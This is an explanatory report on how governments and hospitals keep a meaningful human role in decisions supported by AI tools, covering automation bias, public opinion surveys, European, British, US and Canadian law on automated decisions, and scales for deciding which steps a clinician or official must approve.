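# Keeping a human role in government and clinical decisions supported by AI

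## What a human role is and what it is for

Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use AI tools to process cases. An AI tool is software that uses a learned model to rank cases, draft text or recommend a decision. A learned model gets its patterns from past data instead of following rules someone wrote. The organisation that uses the tool is its deployer, and most deployers promise that a person stays in charge. The human role is whatever that person actually does, which can range from carefully rechecking every case to just clicking a button.

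Suppose a man of 58 comes to the front desk of an emergency department with an aching jaw and nausea. The nurse takes his pulse and blood pressure and types in the complaint, and the screen shows an urgency score of 4, on a scale from 1 ("now") to 5 ("can wait"). Jaw pain with nausea can be signs of a heart attack. The nurse can keep the score or change it.

In the second case, a real one, Amsterdam piloted an AI tool called Smart Check to find possible welfare fraud. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the tool used municipal records (addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims) to give each application a risk score. Applications with high scores went to a benefits officer for extra scrutiny. The tool disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and the city eventually suspended it.

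Both screens do triage, sorting people or cases by urgency or risk to determine who gets attention first, or at all. The same two workplaces also use AI for records. For example, an ambient scribe listens to the nurse's conversation with the patient and drafts the note. They use it for decisions too, as when a tool recommends a diagnosis or recommends that the officer stop a payment. These uses overlap. Putting a man at the back of the queue because of his score is in effect a decision about him, and an error in a drafted note can affect a later decision.

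### The basic terms

The nurse and the officer are both reviewers, meaning clinicians or officials who check an AI tool's output before it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the tool's recommendation.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the tool acts while a person watches and can step in. In practice, the two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the nurse is called away, the man has no place in the queue yet under an in-the-loop arrangement, whereas under an on-the-loop arrangement he already has place 4 and will keep it until somebody objects.

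Many people use "human in the loop" more loosely than that. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition that asks only for human input "at some level", which they call practically meaningless. They trace the phrase to control engineering, where sensors send data to an operator and the operator's instructions go back to the machine. A benefits decision has no such return path, so they would rather drop the metaphor. Their criticism of the loose usage is fair, but most of it doesn't apply to the narrow definitions, because each specifies whether the tool waits or acts by default, which anyone can check.

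Smart Check flagged some applications for a person to review. The rest got no extra scrutiny, so the officer handling the flagged applications could not see what the tool had missed.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it failed to flag, despite evidence against it. In the first form, the reviewer accepts wrong advice, as when the nurse hears about the jaw pain but leaves the machine's 4 unchanged. In the second, the reviewer overlooks something because no alert appeared, as when a nurse who would normally read the allergy list skips it. An officer who never receives the unflagged files is not showing automation bias, because the officer cannot see the evidence in them. The remedy in that case is to change the workflow rather than to make the officer more alert. How strong the bias is among working clinicians and officials is a question for experiments.

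### Four purposes

Policies that call for a person in the process seldom specify what the person is there to do. There are at least four candidates.

One purpose is catching errors, where the reviewer notices that an output is wrong by the deployer's own standard, as when the nurse moves the man from 4 to 2. Another is judging unusual cases, which is easily confused with catching errors but needs different skills. For example, a claimant may have changed address five times in a year because she is hiding from a violent former partner. Her risk score may accurately reflect the pattern in the data, but the pattern means something different in her case. Finding that out takes someone who knows what to ask and has permission to depart from the usual treatment.

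The third purpose is accountability to the public, through a named person who can explain the decision and answer for it to a patient, an employer or a court. The last purpose is to let the affected person be heard by someone who can understand what they say and act on it.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another.

- **Errors caught, nobody heard.** An officer who investigates a file flagged by Smart Check can discover that the suspicion is baseless and clear it. Yet applicants often got no clear reason for the suspicion and no effective way to contest it, as the Max Planck Society notes.
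- **Unusual cases judged, errors missed.** An agency sends every complicated claim to an experienced officer and lets the tool settle the simple ones. The woman in hiding gets a good hearing. A man with one job and one mistyped income figure gets a wrong refusal that no one reads.
- **Someone to account, errors missed.** A hospital doctor signs sixty AI-drafted discharge summaries at the end of a shift without opening most of them. Every summary carries a responsible name, and the wrong doses go out with it.
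- **A person heard, the unusual case unjudged.** A helpline worker listens patiently to a claimant's story and types it into the file, but has no authority to change the outcome. Some would deny that this counts as being heard at all.

Asking whether an arrangement "has a human in it" is therefore almost useless until someone says which of the four jobs the human is supposed to do.

### What the public accepts

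People are much more willing to accept medical decisions made by AI when a doctor is involved. The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed 5,330 US adults and published the results in November 2026. Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that 56% would be comfortable with AI deciding a diagnosis or treatment if their own doctor could overrule it. Only 9% would accept such decisions without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimate their patients' comfort with AI-driven decisions. In a parallel survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with them.

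Gallup also varied whether the AI or the doctor goes first. For medical images such as X-rays, 53% were comfortable with AI doing the review if a doctor could override it, 52% with a doctor doing the review with some help from AI, and 13% with no doctor involved. For medication decisions, the three figures were 49%, 45% and 11%. People want a doctor involved, but seem not to care much whether the doctor or the AI looks first. Deployers therefore have a good deal of freedom over the order of work, and little guidance from public opinion on which order to choose.

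For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about eight tasks. For each task, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to it if a human does a final review, or not open to it.

| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with final human review (%) | Not open to it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 26 | 52 | 12 |
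| Booking appointments | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Repeat prescriptions | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Note-taking in the consultation | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Reading scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Telling patients what lab tests mean | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Decisions on insurance claims | 5 | 38 | 46 |

The bottom row shows that a final human review does not win over a majority for AI in insurance claims, since more people reject AI outright than accept it in both forms combined. The right-hand column is easy to misread. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 41% don't want AI making a diagnosis on its own, but in Pew's question those 41% rejected AI diagnosis even with a human checking it.

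Pew also found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable, and 30% comfortable, with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. This appears to contradict Gallup's 56%, which is odd because Gallup's version gives AI more of the decision. The most likely explanation is that Gallup's question mentioned the doctor's power to override the AI, while Pew's asked about the use of AI in general. Sampling is a less likely but possible explanation. Pew recruits its panel at random, and Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, gives a margin of error of 1.8 points, but after refusals and dropouts, only 3% of the people originally approached end up answering.

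The polls also differ on the trend. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) uses the Gallup data to describe patients as growing more comfortable with AI decisions. But in a smaller poll for Ohio State University's medical center, 42% of 1,007 people were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*, 2026).

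There are fewer comparable figures for public services. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the closest match, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in those decisions at all, and 26% would let it assist with parole. The sample came from a non-random online panel, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's. The share who would accept unsupervised decisions is still close to Gallup's 9%.

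People outside the United States appear more relaxed, at least in an online survey that the Boston Consulting Group ran in 44 countries. *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% of respondents endorsed full AI autonomy in digital government services, while 65% wanted a human involved. The 65% combines people who wanted a human in every transaction with people who wanted one only for complex services, leaving the simple ones to AI. Respondents were least comfortable with automated decisions to grant approval or access to public services, where 52% were comfortable and 41% uncomfortable. All respondents were regular internet users, and the firm advises governments on such services.

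Averages like these can also hide the views of the people most affected by the decisions. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about welfare decisions. Respondents chose between a human administrator with a longer wait, for example eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit claimants were less willing than other people to take the AI. Claimants could estimate non-claimants' views without bias, but non-claimants misjudged claimants' views even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. An agency that uses a general opinion poll to decide how large a human role to keep will therefore tend to make it too small for its own clients.

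People apparently want a human involved for more than catching errors. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked 1,397 US adults what they would prefer if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Many of the British participants in the welfare study likewise preferred human case workers even when speed and accuracy were equal. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, reads the scan result as a lack of trust in AI. It fits equally well with a wish for somebody who will listen and take responsibility for the result, or with a hunch that two readers are better than one.

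### The objection

These findings measure how much people like the promise of a human role. One objection is that the promise can reassure people without protecting them. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and draw on Ben Green's study of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Where the assumption is false, Green argues, the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and escape blame for the results by pointing to the reviewer. The law can add to the incentive to include a human reviewer, since some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

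In the Gallup figures, mentioning a doctor who can override the machine raised public comfort by 47 percentage points. That gain doesn't depend on the doctor ever overriding anything, so a deployer might be tempted to provide a human role in name only. Claimants may be harder to win over. In the welfare study, telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

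None of this proves that reviewers fail. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but a pair can do worse than its stronger member and still do better than the person alone. Wilson and colleagues also think well-designed combinations have promise. They ask for evidence from real workplaces on how often reviewers override the tool, how often they accept its output, what they can see when they do, and whether their intervention affects the outcome.

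## What the law requires

Wilson and colleagues want workplaces to find out whether a reviewer's intervention affects the outcome. European and British data protection law applies much the same test, called meaningful human involvement, which is met only if a person really influenced the decision rather than just signing it. A decision that fails the test counts as solely automated, and special rules apply to it.

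Those rules apply if the tool makes a decision about a person, the decision significantly affects that person, and no human meaningfully takes part in it. A deployer has to check these three conditions in that order.

### A decision with a significant effect

The questions come from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The UK GDPR is the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

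The ICO defines "decision" broadly, as any conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. Software that only applies a rule people have already set doesn't make a decision. If a business accepts only certain payment cards, it made the decision when it drew up the list. By the same reasoning, a program that rejects every benefit claim filed after the deadline is applying the agency's decision. Smart Check's risk score and the emergency department's urgency score are different, because each is an evaluation of a person.

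Benefits agencies can usually tell quickly whether a decision is significant, because granting or refusing a public service, a benefit or a licence has a legal effect. The question is harder for hospitals. The ICO tells deployers to consider effects on health, including access to medical treatment, so an urgency score that keeps a man with a heart attack in the waiting room counts as significant. The same score may only make a man with a sprained wrist wait an extra hour. The ICO advises deployers to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident that they can separate the people who will suffer significant effects from those who won't. That advice seems to apply clearly to a triage queue, because the tool might fail to tell those two men apart.

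### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected a version of an objection suppliers can raise, that their tool only produces a number and somebody else decides.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data. A benefits agency will normally need a law that authorises the decision, because a claimant who depends on the money is hardly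 free to refuse consent.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that lenders make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The key fact, according to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a note by the law firm TLT, was that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The court also saw a gap in protection if the score didn't count as a decision, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

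The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the deployer even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. In a later case, C-203/22 (2025), the same court held that a person refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data.

The SCHUFA reasoning could easily apply to public services and health insurance. Suppose a central agency scores claimants for fraud and local offices stop payments in nearly every high-scoring case. Under the court's reasoning, the central agency is making the decisions, even though an official in each local office signs them.

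The court didn't say how often officials must follow a score to meet the "strongly" test. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because officials who check every file and follow an accurate score will agree with it almost as often as officials who check nothing. Telling the two groups apart requires looking at what the officials did before they agreed.

### The UK rules since February 2026

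The UK used to have the same Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". (DUAA is the Act's abbreviation.)

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

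Under Article 22C, a deployer that takes significant decisions solely by automated means must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision and determines whether it was solely automated, from human intervention, which comes afterwards if the affected person asks for it. The deployer normally has a month to respond to that request.

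Article 22B matters most to hospitals because it keeps a prohibition for sensitive data, including health data. A deployer may not take a significant decision solely by machine if the decision uses such data even partly, unless the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest. In the public interest case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. Tools that assess disability benefits use health data, and so does almost every clinical tool. The British liberalisation therefore changes much less in medicine than the slogan "allow-with-safeguards" suggests.

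The Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. Police forces may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and a person is meaningfully involved in doing so. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore apparently fall outside that definition if an official could have reviewed it but never did. This test is weaker than the ordinary rule, under which human involvement must be meaningful.

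The definition can also change, because Article 22D lets the government specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement.

### What counts as meaningful

The ICO's draft gives five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
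- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, and the deployer should keep a record of how. Spot checks are therefore not enough. If an agency issues 1,000 refusals and an officer examines 50 of them, the other 950 are solely automated decisions. Spot checks may still be an excellent way to find faults in a tool.

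The review also has to come before the deployer applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. A human in the loop can meet this requirement, but a human on the loop generally can't. If the patient already holds place 4 while the nurse is away, the decision was applied without human involvement. Designing the tool or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

The ICO gives an example of a decision that is not solely automated. A clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager can use the system's data without collecting the evidence again.

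Human involvement is harder to judge when a decision passes through a longer chain of automated steps. In October 2026 the regulator published its expectations for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful. For example, an officer who approves the final letter may not know that an agent discarded a claimant's evidence at an earlier step.

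The guidance apparently isn't final yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The previous version stays available until the regulator finishes the update, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO had become the Information Commission by 13 November, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

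A statutory code of practice is due after that, though Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. For now, the five criteria are the best indication of how the regulator will read the Act, but unlike the Act, they aren't binding.

### One refusal under the five criteria

In the earlier example, nobody read the refusal of the man with one job and one mistyped income figure. Suppose the agency now adds an officer. The tool recommends refusing his claim because his income is too high. The officer sees his name, the recommendation and two buttons. "Agree" sends the refusal letter, and "disagree" passes the case to a manager. His payslip, which shows the correct figure, is in another system. She presses "agree" after twenty seconds.

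| Criterion | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the decision in time to affect it | She saw the case before the letter went out, but checked nothing | Partly |
| Can influence the outcome | "Disagree" would have held the letter back | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to alter it | Only the manager can reverse a recommendation | Doubtful |
| Has suitable training | She learned which buttons to press, but nothing about the tool's errors | No |
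| Takes the relevant data into account | She never opened the payslip | No |

The draft sets no threshold for passing, but it's hard to see how this refusal could pass, because the decision was solely automated even though it carries an officer's name.

In the UK the agency may still take the decision, as long as it provides the four safeguards and the tool used no sensitive data. If the tool took account of the man's back injury, Article 22B applies and the agency must get his explicit consent or meet one of the stricter conditions. In the EU the agency would need an exception under Article 22 in either case.

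The agency can fix this by putting the payslip next to the income figure, letting the officer reverse the recommendation herself, teaching her where the tool goes wrong and giving her time to look. (A later section covers what training works.) If she then misreads the payslip and refuses the claim anyway, her involvement was meaningful, but the man has still been wrongly refused. The legal test concerns the part a person played in the decision, so passing it does not guarantee that a deployer's reviewers catch mistakes.

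### Enforcement

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority confirmed a fine of about €825 million, the second-largest under the GDPR, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, but the complaint came from France. It came from a human rights association that represented more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL.

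Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The Dutch authority also found that the systems had deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. It classed these as automated decisions because no one was involved in making them, and as significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn.

Uber is appealing the fine. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also told reporters that the regulator had examined policies Uber abandoned years ago, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). The violations took place from 2018 to 2022.

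The Uber case shows that breaching Article 22 can be very expensive, and that even a temporary suspension can count as a significant decision. It gives little guidance on the harder question of token reviewers, because the regulator found that Uber had no reviewer at all. A hospital whose doctors click "approve" sixty times an hour can't tell from the Uber decision whether it complies with Article 22.

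Such cases are probably common. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, apparently without realising it. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely impact, cites a government survey in which organisations that use AI gave a more favourable account. In that survey, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The two findings cover different groups and uses, so they don't strictly conflict, but an organisation's own report that it checks outputs is weak evidence of meaningful involvement.

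### Rules for decisions that a person does take part in

If a person meaningfully takes part in a decision, Article 22 and its British successors do not apply, however much the tool influenced the outcome. The rest of data protection law still applies, and other laws provide some of the missing protection.

**The EU's AI Act** imposes duties according to what a tool is for, whether or not a person signs off on the result. Its high-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and health services, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires makers to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,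 to follow the maker's instructions, to monitor the tool, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell people when a tool on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, although two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification. A hospital could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a human on the loop and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

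The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Until those dates, deployers in the EU are subject to Article 22 and any further requirements in national law.

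**The United States** has no general equivalent of Article 22. Several states instead reserve particular decisions for licensed professionals:

- *Insurers' denials in California.* Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination, and the tool may not rest its output solely on group data.
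- *Insurers' denials in Arizona.* HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review a denial individually when it rests on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.
- *Therapy in Illinois.* A 2025 law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

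The California and Arizona laws restrict refusals but leave insurers free to automate approvals. That seems sensible, since patients seldom need protection from an approval. Arizona's wording comes close to the British test, because a medical director who adopts the tool's recommendation without opening the patient's record has relied solely on another source. But proving that requires evidence of what the director read.

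The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued to federal agencies in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. "Principal basis" covers more than decisions based solely on AI, so an agency can't avoid the requirements just by having a person sign off. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training and suitable human oversight. People affected should also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "where appropriate", a phrase that gives agencies a lot of discretion. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements.

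**Canada** requires more human involvement when a decision could have more serious effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal institutions and applies to tools that assist officials as well as tools that replace them. Before using a tool, an institution completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns an impact level from I to IV. Effects at level I are brief and reversible, while those at level IV are irreversible and permanent. At levels I and II, the tool may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision.

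This model usefully states in advance when a person must be involved, so that staff time goes to the cases with the most at stake. Its weak point is that the institution that wants the tool fills in the questionnaire. The level also applies to the system as a whole, even though a decision that is minor for most people can be ruinous for one of them. The directive does not cover most Canadian hospitals, because provinces run health care.

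Australia is taking a lighter approach by requiring organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes a significant decision or substantially informs one. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) notes that the rule can cover software that is a key factor in a human's decision. The rule lets people know that a tool is involved, but it doesn't give human reviewers more authority or time.

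### Prohibition or permission

The EU prohibits solely automated decisions and lists exceptions. The UK, outside sensitive data, permits them and lists safeguards.

The main argument for prohibition is that it protects people who never object. Safeguards such as the right to contest help only after the decision, and only if the person notices it, understands it and has the energy to challenge it. A claimant may have missed the rent by then. A prohibition puts the burden on the deployer before the decision. It also usually requires a public agency to get a law passed before it lets a machine refuse people, which at least exposes the plan to debate. Public opinion gives prohibition some support. The ICO's impact assessment cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers taking important decisions about them without human involvement.

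Many automated decisions, however, do no harm, and people may well prefer a benefit award today to one in eight weeks. The ICO lists faster processing and more consistent application of the rules among the potential gains. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, though a tool can flag fraud for an officer without deciding anything.

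A better argument for permitting automated decisions is that it lets deployers be honest about them. Under a prohibition, a deployer with a fast tool and few staff has a strong reason to hire someone to click "agree" and call the result a human decision. The affected person then gets neither a real review nor the rights that come with an automated decision. If the law permits automated decisions, the deployer can admit that the tool decides and assign its staff to the cases that people contest.

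Permitting automated decisions weakens the incentive for token human review but does not remove it. A British agency can still avoid all four safeguards, including explanations and reviews on request, by describing an officer's click as meaningful involvement. How much more honest agencies have become under the new rules will depend on whether the regulator checks such descriptions, and the rules are too recent to tell.

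For refusals of benefits or treatment, prohibition looks like the better default, because an undetected mistake harms someone who may be unable to challenge it. The case for permission is much stronger for approvals. Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement distinguishes refusals from approvals, although the British rules for the police come close, since they apply only to decisions with adverse effects.

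## Choosing which steps a person must decide

The law sets a minimum human role for some decisions, such as refusing a disability benefit. Organizations that use AI have to work out the rest themselves, and they usually need to plan for each step of a decision rather than the decision as a whole. To renew a prescription, a clinic has to confirm who the patient is, find the old prescription, ask about side effects, decide whether the drug is still right and send the order to a pharmacy. It can leave some of these steps entirely to software and keep a doctor involved in others.

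### A scale for single steps

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. The scale rates a task and the action that follows from it in a particular workflow, rather than the software itself. The same model can therefore operate at level A0 in one clinic and level A3 in another.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
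| A0 | Informational support | The tool lists the patient's current drugs |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The tool suggests a lower dose, and the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The tool fills in the prescription, and the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The tool renews any drug on an agreed list by itself |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The tool adjusts the dose over months as new readings arrive |

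At A2, the tool prepares an action ready to execute, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before it is carried out. At A3, nobody authorises the individual case at the time. A2 therefore has a human in the loop, while A3 has a human on the loop if somebody is watching, and otherwise has no human role. The benefits officer who pressed "agree" after twenty seconds without opening the payslip was nominally working at A2, but was in practice working at A3 because the authorisation was not informed.

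Other scales draw the important line in about the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the shift from advice to delegated execution at the fourth of its six levels. A draft law that Utah posted in November 2026 has three classes of tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). "Assistive" tools wait for a clinician's decision, "directive" tools act first under an approved written protocol, and "integrated autonomous" tools diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same step.

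### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been testing the move from A2 to A3 since January 2026. The state waived some of its rules so that the startup Doctronic could renew prescriptions by chatbot. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor (AP, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

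Under the pilot's design, doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the tool works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. The decision to renew therefore starts at A2 and moves to A3 at request 251. The later reviews can reveal a fault before the tool repeats it, but they don't return the decision to A2, because the patient may already have taken the pills.

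Progress has been slow. AP reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah in March to halt the program, citing side effects and drug interactions. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, which means the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. A renewal can therefore require a diagnosis, even though it looks clerical. That is a reason to divide the step further, since asking about new symptoms is easy to automate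 but judging the answer is much harder.

### Five criteria

The scale describes how much control a person has over a step, but a deployer needs other grounds for choosing the level.

The obvious criterion for requiring a person's decision is how much harm a mistake could do. Two tools with equal autonomy can differ greatly in this respect, and *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* contrasts an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent given to a trial participant. But the harm depends on how the output is used. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a summary of a police incident is administrative until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. That approach would be too broad for a hospital,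 because appointment reminders would get the same scrutiny as chemotherapy doses. Tracing who reads each output and what they do with it is more work but more useful.

A person should decide any step that can't be reversed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that drafting an order and placing it involve different degrees of agency, and recommends putting human oversight before irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal check at the end. Correcting a mistake doesn't always reverse its effects. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but the recipient may already have been evicted.

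Whether a person must decide a step also depends on how much judgement the rule leaves. Applying a filing deadline takes none, but deciding whether "the applicant has a pressing medical need" means weighing the facts, which should normally be done by a person who can be asked for reasons.

A reviewer also needs a way to check the output independently. An officer can compare an income figure with a payslip, but no comparable record can confirm a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud next year. The officer can examine the evidence for suspicion, but their approval adds little to the tool's prediction.

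Volume limits what reviewers can do. If an office gets 400 cases a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, checking them all takes about 67 hours. Two officers working seven hours each would have roughly two minutes per case, so they could click through every case but would seldom have time to check one properly. High volume also means that one fault can harm many people quickly, so steps that run at A3 need regular sampling.

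These criteria can conflict. A severe, irreversible step that the reviewer can't check is a bad candidate for A2, because the approval would only appear to protect people. The deployer should either supply the missing evidence or let a person decide without a recommendation from the AI.

Levels can also change as evidence comes in. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises the association's October 2026 framework, under which an AI tool should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Liu and Liu propose that deployers record what each tool may do and under which conditions, and withdraw permission when those conditions are no longer met.

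### Two services, step by step

Here is how the criteria might apply to repeat prescriptions at an ordinary clinic.

| Step | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient that the supply is low | A3 | A needless reminder does little harm |
| Show current drugs and recent blood tests | A0 | The doctor can open the record itself |
| Ask about side effects and new symptoms | A3 | Easy to standardise, if any new symptom goes to a clinician |
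| Decide that drug and dose are still right | A2 | Requires judgement, and the harm may be severe |
| Send the authorised order to the pharmacy | A3 | The decision settles what to send |
| Refuse the renewal or stop the drug | A1 | Sudden withdrawal can be dangerous |

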